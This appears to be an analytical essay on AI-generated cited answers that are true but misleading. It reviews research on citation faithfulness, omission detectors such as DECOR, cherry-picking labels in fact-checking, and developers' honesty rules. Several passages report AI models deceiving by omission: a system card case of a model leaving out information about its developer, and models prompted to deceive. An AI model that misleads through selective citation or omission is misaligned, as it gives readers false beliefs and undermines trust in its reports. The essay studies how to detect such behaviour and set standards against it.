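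The control doesn't explain why these rates are so far below 57%. In this test, removing the phrase restored the original input, so the model gave its original answer and never cited the document for that claim. Wallat and colleagues counted only cases in which the phrase reappeared in the new answer, but a similar restriction would probably raise the 14.0% to only about 20%. Most of the gap more likely comes from the different model and instructions. The new study used Qwen2.5-7B, which is much smaller than Command R+.

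The control mattered more for documents that the model had already cited elsewhere in its answer. The researchers had chosen these documents for having a citation, so the citation rate without the added phrase was 100%. With the phrase, the model cited them somewhere in the new answer 79% to 90% of the time, which would look like strong evidence of post-rationalization without the control. But when the researchers counted only citations for the claim in question, adding the phrase raised the rate by 11 to 20 points.

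Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct final answers. None cited more faithfully than the original. One, R-Search, did slightly worse on the web pages, at 5.9% compared with the original's 2.9%. The study could probably have detected an improvement of about seven points, but not a small one. It also gave the agents fixed passages instead of letting them search, so it doesn't rule out that the training helps when agents choose their own sources.

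The result is plausible because the reward ignored citations, so an agent was not penalized for attaching the wrong one. The researchers suggest planting phrases during training and penalizing a model whose citation follows them. But an altered document does contain the claim's words, and the agent was told to answer only from the documents, so it may have cited the altered one because it was following instructions. Nobody has checked by hand how often that is the better explanation.

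#### Changing the facts in the documents

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, avoided this ambiguity by changing facts instead of adding phrases. They found a value, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the documents, and replaced it throughout the documents with a false one. The model had used the documents if it then gave the false value, and had relied on memory if it still gave the original.

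Across six fairly small models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the answers that the researchers could classify came from memory. Within one family of models, the rate generally rose with size, probably because larger models remember more. It also depended on how wrong the new date was. For one model, it was 4.6% when the date was off by 2 to 5 years and 16.3% when it was off by more than a century. Ignoring an absurd date is often sensible, so the lower figure may be a better guide to ordinary use.

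The four larger models still gave citations for 89% to 100% of the answers that came from memory, about as often as for the other answers. Automatic support checkers did no better than chance at telling the two kinds apart. Abbas and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable, because a model answering from memory picks a source that agrees with its answer. That is a good argument about normal use, but in the experiment the documents gave a different date from the answer, so a good support checker should have detected the mismatch. The poor result must be partly due to flaws in the checkers.

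van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and found that its decision to cite depended heavily on whether the document and the question named the same thing. When they strengthened the parts of the model involved by 20%, it supplied over 90% of the citations it had been missing, with almost no change in its answers. This suggests that answering and citing are partly separate processes, at least in this model.

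### Does it matter where the answer came from?

Someone could object that readers only need the cited source to support the claim. If an article confirms that Heath Ledger played the Joker, it makes little difference whether the model's answer came from the article or from its training. People also write down things they remember and then look up a reference, and nobody thinks less of a historian for doing this with a date.

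The objection works well for simple facts that a single source can settle, but it is weaker when sources disagree. Suppose a model learned in training, perhaps from advertisements, that the supplement works, and then cites trial A because it agrees. The reader assumes that the system drew its conclusion from the research, when it started with the conclusion and found research to match. Trial A is still evidence, but the reader learns very little from the system finding a favorable trial, because it would have looked for one whatever the other trials showed.

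An unfaithful citation also misleads people about what would change the answer. If the journal retracted trial A, a reader might expect the system to stop recommending the supplement, but a system that relied on memory could still recommend it and cite trial B.

But faithfulness doesn't make an answer fair. A system could read the reports of trials A, B and C, base its whole answer on them, and never look for the other seven trials. All three citations would be faithful as well as correct, and the reader would still come away with a false belief. Measuring faithfulness is therefore useful mainly for showing how a system reached its answer, and it can't replace checking what the answer left out.

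### Scoring what an answer leaves out

Researchers can calculate recall and precision from just the answer and the pages it cites. To score omissions, they also need a description of what the answer should have covered, and they have tried several kinds.

| Method | What it checks | Ground truth it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Required facts | Whether the answer includes each fact on a list | A list that somebody has written in advance |
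| Reference recall | How many of the important sources the answer cites | A bibliography that is close to complete |
| Candidate pool | Whether the documents read match the pool's average | Every document in the pool, scored for direction |
| Wider literature | Whether each claim agrees with research beyond its citations | A verdict on each claim that experts can revise |

#### Lists of required facts

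Researchers often call required facts "nuggets". *Clarify-Then-Search* (2026) gives each one a weight and has an AI judge decide whether the answer covers it fully, partly or not at all. An answer that mentions the main idea but drops a critical qualifier gets only partial credit. The judge must not give credit for anything the answer doesn't state, however obvious.

Jeong scored answers to the unsolved biomedical questions with a similar checklist:

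score = Σ wᵢvᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Each item has a weight w from 1 to 3, and v is 1 if the answer meets the item, 0.5 if it partly does, and 0 if it doesn't. An item can be a fact to mention, an uncertainty to acknowledge, a claim to back with real evidence, or a mistake to avoid. One question was whether treatments aimed at the brain's waste-clearance system could prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease. A good answer had to acknowledge that no such treatment had entered a trial for Alzheimer's and avoid calling any of them proven.

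A checklist for the supplement might look like this:

| Item | Weight | Three-sentence answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions that three trials found a benefit | 1 | 1 |
| Mentions that six trials found no effect | 3 | 0 |
| Mentions that one trial found harm | 2 | 0 |
| Avoids claiming that the supplement works | 2 | 1 |

The answer scores 3/8 (0.375), below the 0.5 that Jeong required for a pass. It gets two of its three points for not claiming that the supplement works, although most readers will conclude that it does.

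Writing the list before grading makes the scores more consistent. The correlation between AI judges rose from 0.35, when they rated answers on general qualities, to 0.82 with fixed checklists. But judges can agree on scores even when the list is incomplete. According to *DRBench Pro* (2026), developers of such tests take the expected content from expert reports, Wikipedia, AI-generated criteria, or graphs of research topics. Any of these could omit trials D to J.

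Using another model's answer as the standard is especially risky. Jeong had a model write a reference answer for each question, and an AI judge found that about 74% of the citations in these answers didn't support their claims. Jeong therefore used the answers only as background for the checklists, which a model also drafted.

#### Lists of sources

When experts have surveyed a subject, a developer can count how many of the survey's references an AI report also cites. As with the list of facts in *EG-GRPO*, the score rewards balance only if the survey includes the unfavorable evidence. In Greenberg's study of β amyloid, the reviews made the imbalance worse. The score also gives no credit for good sources that the experts missed.

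A related score, evidence recall, measures how much of the relevant material a system finds. *HiEviDR-Bench* (2026) found that deep research systems didn't consistently beat ordinary RAG on it, and with some models they did worse. Their advantage came more from leaving out irrelevant material and connecting the rest to the report, which makes the report tidier but not necessarily more complete.

Neither kind of list measures the direction of the evidence. The candidate-pool average that Xiao and colleagues use measures it, but only for a fixed set of documents.

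#### Checking claims against the wider literature

*DeepFact*, by Huang and colleagues, checks a report's claims against research the report didn't cite. Its checker uses the whole report as context, searches for relevant papers and queries each one in detail. It then classifies each claim as supported, contradicted or left unsettled by the literature.

To test such a checker, the researchers needed claims with known verdicts, and experts could not reliably supply those verdicts. The researchers recruited experts with PhD-level knowledge to check claims from AI reports in their own fields, and hid test claims among the real ones. The experts judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly. The researchers had planted errors in about four in five of the test claims, so the experts must have missed many of those errors.

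The researchers then let AI checkers challenge the experts' verdicts. A checker that disagreed had to give its evidence, and an expert decided whether its case was stronger than the existing one. After three rounds of challenges, the experts' accuracy on the hidden claims reached 90.9%. Experts seem to be much better at settling a specific dispute than at searching a literature for a problem that may not exist. But in 2.8% of cases, an expert abandoned a correct verdict because of an AI checker's mistaken challenge.

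The resulting test has 944 claims from 20 reports. Excluding claims with planted errors, 27.0% of those in the main test set lacked support in the literature. The researchers deliberately picked important and risky claims, so this isn't the rate for a typical sentence. Their checker matched the final verdicts 83.4% of the time using GPT-4.1 and 87.2% using GPT-5, compared with 58.5% for the best conventional fact-checking tool.

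This kind of checking is expensive. Building the test took more than 400 hours of expert work. With GPT-4.1, the checker cost $1.16 per claim, or about $350 for a report with 300 claims. Checking related claims in groups of ten reduced the cost to $0.21 per claim, but accuracy fell to 76.3%.

Even a perfect checker of this kind might pass the supplement answer, because a search of the whole literature would confirm all three of its sentences, which report that trials A, B and C each found a benefit. The checker would reject "The supplement improves sleep", which the ten trials together don't support, but the answer doesn't include that claim. To catch the problem, an auditor would have to work out what readers are likely to conclude from the answer and check that conclusion too.

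## Can misleading but true answers be detected?

A detector for misleading answers has to identify what is missing, which is harder than identifying something false. Most tests of deception in language models don't check for omissions.

### What deception tests look for

Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 deception benchmarks in April 2026 and distinguish three ways of deceiving. Fabrication is producing false content, such as a trial K that nobody ran. Omission is leaving out relevant true information. Pragmatic distortion is misleading with technically true statements, through framing, selective emphasis or implicature. The supplement answer combines omission and pragmatic distortion, since it leaves out seven trials and presents the other three as if they settled the question.

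The survey lists two kinds of misleading citation under pragmatic distortion: "real citations used out of context" and, for systems that mislead in pursuit of a goal, "real sources used selectively". But its three attribution benchmarks test only for fabrication.

Shi and colleagues report that all 50 benchmarks test fabrication, 18% test omission and only three touch on pragmatic distortion. The number testing fabrication should probably be 49, because their table lists one benchmark, on declining unanswerable questions, under omission alone. The three that touch on pragmatic distortion involve a game of hidden roles, flattery that accepts a user's framing, and unethical persuasion. None of them is mainly about misleading truths.

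A test for fabrication only has to check whether each statement is true. A test for omission also has to specify what the answer should have said, for example with a checklist of required facts. Testing for pragmatic distortion requires a further judgment about what readers will infer. Shi and colleagues suggest that any benchmark of factual questions could have a second version that scores whether a model reports all the relevant facts and frames them fairly.

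The shortage of such tests matters because detectors trained on false statements are worse at catching statements that are true but misleading, as Berger (2026) found in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*.

### Auditing an answer fact by fact

DECOR, the detector by Cai and colleagues that uses the four dimensions of Information Manipulation Theory, takes the list of facts from the material the model had when it wrote its response, so an expert doesn't need to write the list.

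First, a language model splits this context into single facts and gives each one a weight. Background facts get 1, facts that affect how people interpret the response get 2, and facts that the main conclusion depends on get 3. In one test case, a model had to promote a new private college that had no strong job placement rates and no elite partnerships. The fact that the model was promoting a college got a weight of 1, and the two unfavorable facts got 3 each.

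Next, DECOR compares the response with each fact and gives four scores, for leaving the fact out (quantity), falsifying it (quality), sidestepping it (relation) and obscuring it (manner). Each score is 0, 0.33, 0.66 or 1. The response about the college said that the college was "actively expanding" its partnerships, and DECOR gave it a quantity score of 1 for omitting that the college had no elite partnerships.

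Finally, DECOR averages the four scores for each fact and combines the results into an index from 0 to 1:

index = Σ wᵢmᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of fact i and mᵢ is the average of its four scores.

The table applies this formula to the supplement answer. The scores are invented for illustration and do not come from DECOR. They rest on the assumptions that all three facts have a weight of 3 and that the answer's only fault is leaving out two of them.

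| Fact in the context | Quantity | Quality | Relation | Manner | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three trials found a benefit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Six trials found no effect | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| One trial found harm | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Index | | | | | 0.17 | 0.67 |

The supplement answer completely omits two of the three decisive facts but gets an index of only 0.17. An answer that mentioned all three but had a slight fault of every kind on each would get 0.33. If the index were the highest of the four scores instead of their average, the supplement answer would get 0.67.

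Even with a low index, DECOR would rank this answer as more deceptive than a fair answer about the same trials, which would score 0. But a developer who set one cutoff for all answers could easily miss it. Cai and colleagues compared the two ways of combining scores and found that averaging detected deceptive responses better with all 15 models they tried. They think this is because models tend to spread their manipulation over several dimensions. Averaging may work less well for an answer that misleads only by omission, because its manipulation isn't spread out this way.

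#### How well DECOR works

The main test used 600 responses DeepSeek-R1 wrote to prompts that pushed it to deceive. Two experts labeled every response and judged 47% deceptive. With GPT-4o as the auditor, DECOR had an AUROC of 0.935, which is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive response gets a higher index than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing would score 0.5.

Five other methods scored between 0.895 and 0.931, and DECOR only barely beat the best of them. Simply asking GPT-4o whether a response was deceptive scored 0.899. The choice of auditing model mattered more, and using Claude Opus 4.6 raised DECOR's score to 0.974.

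Cai and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. Without the weights, the score fell to 0.910. When they also stopped splitting the context into facts, it fell to 0.891, slightly below the score for simply asking. The list of facts therefore seems to make the four dimensions useful.

DECOR did much worse on 47 longer conversations, where it scored 0.654. The next best method scored 0.597, but each score had a standard deviation of about 0.06, so DECOR's lead is uncertain.

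These results give little evidence about whether DECOR can detect misleading answers that contain only true statements. The deceptive responses in the main test mixed omissions with falsehoods, and Cai and colleagues don't report a separate score for responses without falsehoods. Models falsified facts less often than they omitted or sidestepped them, yet removing the quality dimension, which covers falsification, hurt detection the most, so some of DECOR's success comes from catching falsehoods.

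In one of the paper's failed cases, which is closer to the supplement answer, a salesperson stood to earn a commission by selling a customer with sensitive skin the less suitable product. The salesperson admitted that product B, unlike product A, was made for sensitive skin, and offered to compare them, but still steered the customer toward A. DECOR gave the response 0 on every dimension for every fact. In another case it made the opposite mistake, flagging an honest response's advice to focus on personal well-being as falsely implying a health problem.

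The test prompts also made deception unusually easy to spot. In one, a marketing manager explains that similar headphones cost about $80 and that the aim is to create the illusion of a steep discount. DECOR counts that aim as a decisive fact, so the auditor can see the intent to deceive in the context, a clue that few people provide when they ask about a sleep supplement.

#### What counts as the context

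For an AI search system, the natural context would be all the documents it read. If the system had read all ten trial reports, DECOR could show that the answer left out seven of them. If it had read only the reports of trials A, B and C, the list would contain nothing about the others, and the answer could get a perfect 0. DECOR can therefore detect selection during writing but not during the search. Someone who sees only the finished answer can't use DECOR to detect either.

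Because the index is an average, it can also understate how misleading a long report is. Suppose the agent's documents in the invented example also contained 50 facts with a weight of 2, and the auditor found no fault with how the answer treated them. The index would fall from 0.17 to about 0.01, although the reader would be just as wrong about the supplement. A developer could avoid this by looking at the decisive facts separately.

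It can also be hard to say whether an omission is a fault. DECOR scored 0.989 on healthcare prompts but 0.891 on education, where the two experts also agreed least. Cai and colleagues say the experts disagreed because evasive wording is hard to tell from the simplification that teaching requires. Answers to readers' questions also have to simplify, so they may pose the same difficulty.

### The cherry-picking label in fact-checking

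Researchers in automated fact-checking have had a category for cherry-picking since at least 2023. *AVERITEC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) collected 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organizations had investigated. Annotators labeled each claim as supported, refuted, lacking enough evidence, or "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". The last label covers claims on which sources disagree and technically true claims that mislead by omitting important context. Between 6% and 8% of the claims have this label.

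The researchers' own system nearly always failed on this label. Its F1 score, which falls when a system misses cases or raises false alarms, was 0.10. The score rose only to 0.15 when the system received the evidence the annotators had gathered. The system applied the label whenever it found one piece of evidence for a claim and another against it. It often counted extra context as evidence against a claim, and about nine in ten of its uses of the label were wrong.

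Later systems don't seem to have done much better. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) reports F1 scores below 0.18 for every model in its comparison. In the second public competition on the dataset, no system scored above 0.1 on this label or on "not enough evidence", according to Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*

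Overall accuracy can hide a system's weakness at detecting cherry-picking. The best systems listed in *ClaimCheck* (2025) gave the right verdict on 72% to 75% of the claims in the dataset's development set, but a system that never used the cherry-picking label could still judge 92% of those claims correctly.

#### When nothing contradicts the claim

One reason for the low scores, as *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* points out, is that the label covers both conflicting evidence and cherry-picked claims. When sources disagree about a claim, a system can find evidence on both sides. But there may be no evidence against a cherry-picked claim, so a system that searches for some will mark the claim as supported. It would do the same for each sentence of the supplement answer.

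More rigorous logic wouldn't help detect these answers. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, acknowledges the limitation that a claim can be logically sound and still mislead, because readers infer more than the premises support. Splitting a claim into smaller ones can hide the problem further, since each part may be true while the misleading implication is lost.

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) treats missing context as a problem only if adding it would change the verdict on the claim from true to false, or the reverse. This criterion works well for a claim such as "unemployment is rising", which may be true of one country and false of another. But "Trials A, B and C each found a benefit" stays true after someone adds that there were ten trials. A checker would catch this omission only by applying the criterion to the reader's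 conclusion instead of the claim itself.

#### Models that notice a conflict and ignore it

A model may give a one-sided verdict even when the evidence conflicts. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave four recent models the evidence for 150 claims with the AVeriTeC label. The prompt described when to answer "conflicting", told the models not to reduce such cases to one side, and included three examples. In 21.3% to 48.0% of cases, the models still answered that the evidence supported or refuted the claim.

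One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. The evidence contradicted this for healthy people but qualified this for patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for a long time. A panel of three models marked the claim as refuted, with an average confidence of 0.96.

Xu then asked the models, in a fresh conversation, whether there was substantial evidence on both sides. The two models that gave usable results identified the conflict in about two-thirds of the cases they had got wrong. More searching would not fix those errors, because the models already had the evidence and could identify it as mixed.

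The models also gave one-sided verdicts about as often when the evidence was insufficient, which suggests a general tendency to give a verdict rather than withhold one. One possible cause, which Xu mentions but did not test, is that training and testing often reward a confident guess more than an admission of uncertainty.

Some of these errors may be reasonable judgments. Many people would call the claim about masks refuted and treat the patients with lung disease as an exception. Schlichtkrull and colleagues found substantial agreement between annotators overall, but didn't separately report agreement on the cherry-picking label. Xu started an independent check of the label but didn't finish it, so nobody knows how reliable the label is.

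### When someone has already found the missing fact

A misleading but true claim is much easier to detect once a person has identified what it omits. *Beware of deception* (Singamsetty, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) defines a half-truth as a partly true statement that intentionally omits details that would significantly change its meaning. In its example, the statement that electronic gadgets will be mandatory for India's next census omits that the government will provide them.

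In one paper, researchers trained a small language model to sort claims from the fact-checking website PolitiFact into true, half-true and false. The model received each claim with one or two sentences from the fact-checkers' explanation of their verdict. Its F1 score was 0.82, compared with 0.72 for a model that received the whole explanation. The paper reports that the better model caught 71% of the half-truths. But the counts in its table match the test set only if the rows and columns were swapped, which would mean the model caught 85%.

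Both figures are far better than the scores on AVeriTeC's label, but journalists had already done the hard part by finding the omission. The half-true category also included claims other than misleading truths, such as a political advertisement that exaggerated who had benefited from tax cuts.

Without such an explanation, a system has to search for a fact that the claim doesn't mention, and the claim's wording may contain few clues to it. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (Glockner, Hou and Gurevych, 2022) examines how professional fact-checkers refuted 75 pieces of misinformation. The fact-checkers found evidence that directly contradicted the claim in only 20 cases. In 49 cases they had to trace the claim to its source, then show that the source was unreliable or didn't support it. One such claim was that making COVID-19 vaccines could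 kill half a million sharks. No study had been done to show that it wouldn't, so fact-checkers refuted the claim's assumption that the vaccines used a substance from sharks.

These claims were false, but anyone auditing the supplement answer would face a similar difficulty, because nothing in it points to trial D. Yi found that models given only the claim and its context could often work out what readers would conclude from a misleading message. They were much less reliable at identifying how the message misled when that depended on omitted information or outside evidence.

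### Comparing accounts of the same event

Another way to find missing facts is to see what other people reported. Jaradat, Zhang and Li (2024), in *On Context-aware Detection of Cherry-picking in News Reporting*, collected articles from 41 news outlets about 82 controversial events. Their method gathers every statement from the articles about an event, predicts which ones are important, and then checks which of those each article left out.

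A small model that saw only a statement predicted the statement's importance with an F1 score of 0.62. When the researchers added 100 words from a neutral article about the same event, the score rose to 0.87. Their best model reached 0.89 with 500 words. Two articles from outlets with opposite political leanings worked about as well as a neutral one, which is useful because people often disagree about which outlets are neutral.

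The 0.89 measures how well the model judges importance, not how well it detects cherry-picking. To test the whole method, Jaradat and colleagues ran it on 2,453 other events and compared each outlet's average number of missing important statements per article with two websites' ratings of its bias. The correlations were only 0.28 and 0.32, and neither was statistically significant at the usual threshold. A perfect match was unlikely because bias also takes other forms, such as loaded wording. But even the two outlets rated as centrist left out an average of 8.4 important statements per article. Counting every such omission as cherry-picking would flag nearly every article, including some that left statements out only because they were short.

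More recent detectors are designed to explain the omission as well as flag it. *Latent Causal Void* (2026) describes a system that compares an article with related coverage and writes out the missing fact as a sentence. This sentence could give an auditor something specific to check.

Models don't always detect misleading content, even when they have the full story. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) tested whether models could tell when a news preview, made up of a headline and an image, gave a misleading impression of the full story. The models often failed to compare the preview with the story. After training to contrast what readers would understand from each, a model with 8 billion parameters performed at least as well as one with 235 billion. The smaller model could also correct the impression with small edits to the headline.

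Developers could try the same approach on cited answers by giving one question to several AI systems. If one answer mentions trial D and another doesn't, a checker could judge whether the difference would change a reader's conclusion. The checker would not need a complete list of the trials, but at least one system would have to find the missing evidence. Systems that rely on similar search results could all leave out trials D to J, and their agreement would make the omission harder to notice.

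## What should an honesty standard for cited answers require?

A developer or regulator could hold cited answers to one of two standards. The first forbids false statements. The second also forbids false impressions, including those that readers get from true statements. The three-sentence supplement answer meets the first standard but not the second, which seems a good reason to prefer the second. But it is harder to decide when a system has broken the second standard, because impressions are much harder to judge than statements.

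### A rule against false statements

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, argue that AI systems should be judged by whether their statements are true. They considered a rule against damaging falsehoods, but to apply it, a judge would have to trace events well beyond the statement. Such a rule could also miss people who suffered only indirectly, or who never realized they had believed something false. Evans and colleagues therefore prefer a standard that depends on what a system said, regardless of the statement's effects.

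Evans and colleagues call a system truthful if it says only what is true, and honest if it says only what it believes. To check honesty, a judge would need to know what it means for an AI system to believe something. A rule about honesty would also encourage what they call "strategic delusion", in which an honest system comes to believe a false statement because saying it earns a reward.

No AI system can be right every time, so "Truthful AI" proposes banning "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that AI systems of the time should have recognized as "unacceptably likely to be false". The standard can rise as systems improve.

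Much of this argument is also a reason not to police the overall impression an answer gives. A judge can check whether trial A found a benefit with only the sentence and the trial's report, but to decide whether the whole answer misleads, the judge also needs to know what the reader asked, what other evidence exists and what readers tend to conclude.

The first standard leaves too much choice about which true statements to include. Evans and colleagues worry about systems that are good at selecting statements for a purpose, such as a sales assistant that picks whatever is likely to lead to a sale. A rule against false statements would still let that assistant choose among the true ones. There are 1,023 ways to mention at least one of the ten trial results, and only one of them includes all ten. With the scores used earlier, the average of the results mentioned could range from −1, if the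 answer mentions only trial J, to 1.

A ban on false statements might even encourage misleading people with true ones. In the car-selling experiment, participants were more willing to mislead the buyer when they could do it with true statements than when they had to lie. A model trained only against false statements might behave differently from those participants.

Evans and colleagues present their standard as the best target "in the first instance". They expect that later standards might also consider honesty, motive and harm.

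### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Two leading developers already have broader rules. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told models that by default they should not mislead people, either by making untrue statements or by "deliberately withholding" facts that would significantly change what the user believes to be true. Learning about trials D to J would change what the supplement reader believes, so a system that had read them and left them out on purpose would break this rule. OpenAI also forbade models from steering users toward the models' own agenda, and listed selective emphasis as one way of doing that.

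OpenAI replaced this version in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announces a reorganization around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

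Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behavior that Anthropic intends for Claude. Anthropic uses the document in training and tests how well its models follow it. *Honesty & Hallucinations* summarizes the tests for one model, Claude Mythos Preview. Honesty in those tests included not creating false impressions through "framing, omission, or technically-true-but-misleading statements". The supplement answer creates a false impression in at least two of these ways.

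The table applies the two standards to four possible answers about the supplement.

| Answer | Are all its statements true? | Does it avoid a false impression? |
|---|---|---|
| "Trials A, B and C each found a benefit" | Yes | No |
| "The supplement improves sleep, as trials A, B and C found" | No | No |
| "Of ten trials, three found a benefit, six found no effect and one found harm" | Yes | Yes |
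| The same summary, with the wrong year for trial B | No | Yes, on the main point |

The last answer shows that the first standard isn't just a weaker version of the second. A checker that looked only for false statements would rate the first answer above the last, although the last is far more useful to the reader.

### Evidence from system cards

A written rule is weak evidence of how models behave. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec. System cards, in which developers report on a new model's abilities and safety tests, give more direct evidence.

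Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 has a section on "isolated instances of deception by omission". The testers told the model that it could use a search tool and that the user wouldn't see the results, then planted fake ones. In some tests, the model left out information about Anthropic.

As in the supplement case, the reader sees the answer but not everything the system found. It is often hard to tell what an answer has omitted, but these testers knew because they had planted the results themselves. A tester could plant a report of an eleventh supplement trial that found serious harm, then check whether the answer mentions it.

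The case is poor evidence of how often models do this, since Anthropic describes the instances as isolated. A model might also treat news about its own developer differently from news about a sleep trial. The model in this case might have had good reason to doubt the fake results, but then it could have told the user about them and explained why it doubted them.

Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, had the best results of any Claude model on nearly every honesty metric, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*. The summary mentions tests for hallucination, accepting false premises and giving in to pressure. A model could do very well on all of these tests and still leave out trial D.

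### Does a breach require intent?

OpenAI's 2025 rule applies to information that a model withholds "deliberately". An auditor would therefore have to show that the omission in the supplement answer was deliberate. That could take a series of experiments, and the auditor might find that a subagent had unintentionally dropped trial D from a summary.

Evans and colleagues note that law and social custom often punish lying partly because the liar intended to deceive, and that it's unclear how this applies to AI. They define an AI lie by selection rather than intention, as a false statement that a system selects for the speaker's benefit, with little or no effort to make it truthful.

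Requiring intent also creates a loophole. If only deliberate withholding counts, a developer can comply by building a system that stops searching as soon as it finds supporting evidence. Such a system would never find trials D to J, so it would have nothing to withhold. This incentive resembles the one for strategic delusion.

Negligence seems a better test. An omission would be negligent, much as a falsehood can be, if current systems should have found the missing evidence and recognized that it was likely to change the reader's conclusion. An auditor could ask five leading systems the supplement question. If four reported the unfavorable trials and the fifth didn't, the fifth system's omission would probably be negligent. The auditor would also need people to run some searches, in case all five systems missed the same published evidence.

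How thoroughly a system should search depends on what it offers. Someone who waits twenty minutes for a research report can reasonably expect a wider search than someone who gets a summary in two seconds. But the quick summary could at least include a note that it comes from a quick search.

Intent would still affect how serious a breach is and how to fix it. A company that trains its system to hide unfavorable trials deserves harsher treatment than one whose search tool ranks them badly. In either case, people or companies have to bear the responsibility. Evans and colleagues point out that an employee who lies may be personally liable, but nobody can hold an AI system to account in the same way.

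### Who decides what readers would infer?

In its 2025 Spec, OpenAI told models to be forthright about what they know, especially "anything a reasonable user might find surprising or consequential". Seven unfavorable trials out of ten would surely qualify. But the reasonable user is hypothetical, so someone has to decide what that user would find surprising or consequential.

Developers could use their own models as judges. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements about how models should behave, and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. The premise was that a model should at least satisfy its developer's rules when judged by that developer's own model. This is a sensible minimum, but passing it would not show that readers draw the right conclusions, because a judge from the same developer may miss what the answering model left out.

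Asking readers is more direct. An auditor could show the supplement answer to 100 people and the one-sentence summary of all ten trials to another 100, then ask both groups what most of the trials found. If 60 people in the first group and 10 in the second got it wrong, the selective answer would have misled about half its readers. The second group is needed because some people misunderstand even a fair answer. In the land negotiation, 8% of sellers drew the wrong conclusion from a buyer who told the truth, so a standard that forbade every false impression would rule out almost every answer.

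Surveys like this are too slow and expensive for routine use. An auditor could use them only for disputed answers and for checking whether AI judges correctly predict what readers will conclude. That check matters because automatic detectors are still poor at catching true statements that mislead.

Evans and colleagues suggest that some outside bodies could rule on challenged statements and others could certify whole systems. They also warn that political interests could capture such bodies and use them for censorship or propaganda. The danger is probably greater if a body judges the impressions that answers give, because it would decide which truths an answer has to mention as well as what is true. A government could call any answer about its policies misleading for leaving out the government's favorite figures.

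To limit this risk, Evans and colleagues want rules that prevent egregious untruths without forcing AI systems to agree. A rule about omissions could likewise cover only those that would change the answer to the reader's question. It would clearly cover leaving out seven of the ten trials, but might not cover leaving out who funded trial B.

#### Making the answer state its conclusion

Cited answers would be easier to judge if each one had to begin with a direct reply to the question. The supplement answer could then no longer just give the impression that the supplement improves sleep. It would have to say so, which the ten trials don't support, or admit that most of them found no benefit. An ordinary fact-checker could test either statement. Answers that avoided the question would also be much easier to spot.

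A system could still hide behind a vague reply, such as "there is promising evidence". The standard would need to treat that as a claim about the evidence as a whole. A reasonable version might therefore require four things of a cited answer:

- It replies directly to the question, or admits that it can't.
- Each cited source supports its claim when read in context.
- It mentions any evidence that would change the direct reply and that a current system should have found.
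- It discloses limits that the reader wouldn't expect, such as a very narrow search.

### Hard cases

Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's Spec have obvious answers and don't teach models how to handle difficult cases. A standard for cited answers would have to address several such cases, some of which call for conflicting rules.

#### The reader asks for one side

If a student preparing for a debate asks for the best case for the supplement, trials A, B and C are the right ones to cite. The student knows the case is one-sided, so they won't assume that the other trials agree. Constantin reports that OpenAI's models can take a side when a user asks them to, but should otherwise approach questions objectively. Mowshowitz notes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* that Anthropic calls statements made while playing devil's advocate "performative assertions".

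"Why does the supplement work?" is a harder question, because the reader may be a debater who wants only one side or may believe that the supplement works. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes from the 2026 Spec, OpenAI tells its model to consider "how the user might respond to relevant information". A reader who believes the supplement works would probably want to ask a different question after learning that seven of ten trials found no benefit. A sentence about those trials before the explanation would help that reader and barely inconvenience the debater.

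In a similar example from OpenAI's 2025 Spec, a user asks for an argument that Stalin was a good leader. OpenAI approves of a reply that first mentions the millions of deaths his regime caused, then makes the argument.

Sometimes someone other than the reader wants a one-sided answer. In another 2025 example, a developer building on OpenAI's model tells it to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. The model then gives users only that view, and OpenAI acknowledges that they may not know why. A shop that sells the supplement could likewise set up its chatbot to cite only favorable trials.

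OpenAI's usage policies forbid some forms of intentional deception, and models in ChatGPT must not let outside customization introduce omissions that could keep users from forming informed opinions. But the shop's customers need that second protection at least as much as ChatGPT's users do. A request for advocacy should excuse a selective answer only if the reader made the request or knows about it.

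#### The answer has to be short

A short answer leaves out nearly everything, so a standard can't work by counting omissions. "Probably not: only three of ten trials found a benefit" is ten words long, shorter than the misleading answer. When space is tight, a system should keep the overall result and drop the details of individual trials, which it can offer on request. The 2025 Spec included the same guidance for long lists of side effects from a model's advice or actions.

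This works for the supplement because ten trials are easy to count. If there were 400 studies, a system might have time to read only 12. It could then report how many of the 12 found a benefit and add that it had read only a small part of the literature. The reader would learn less than from a systematic review, but would have no reason to mistake the 12 studies for the whole literature.

#### Balance would itself mislead

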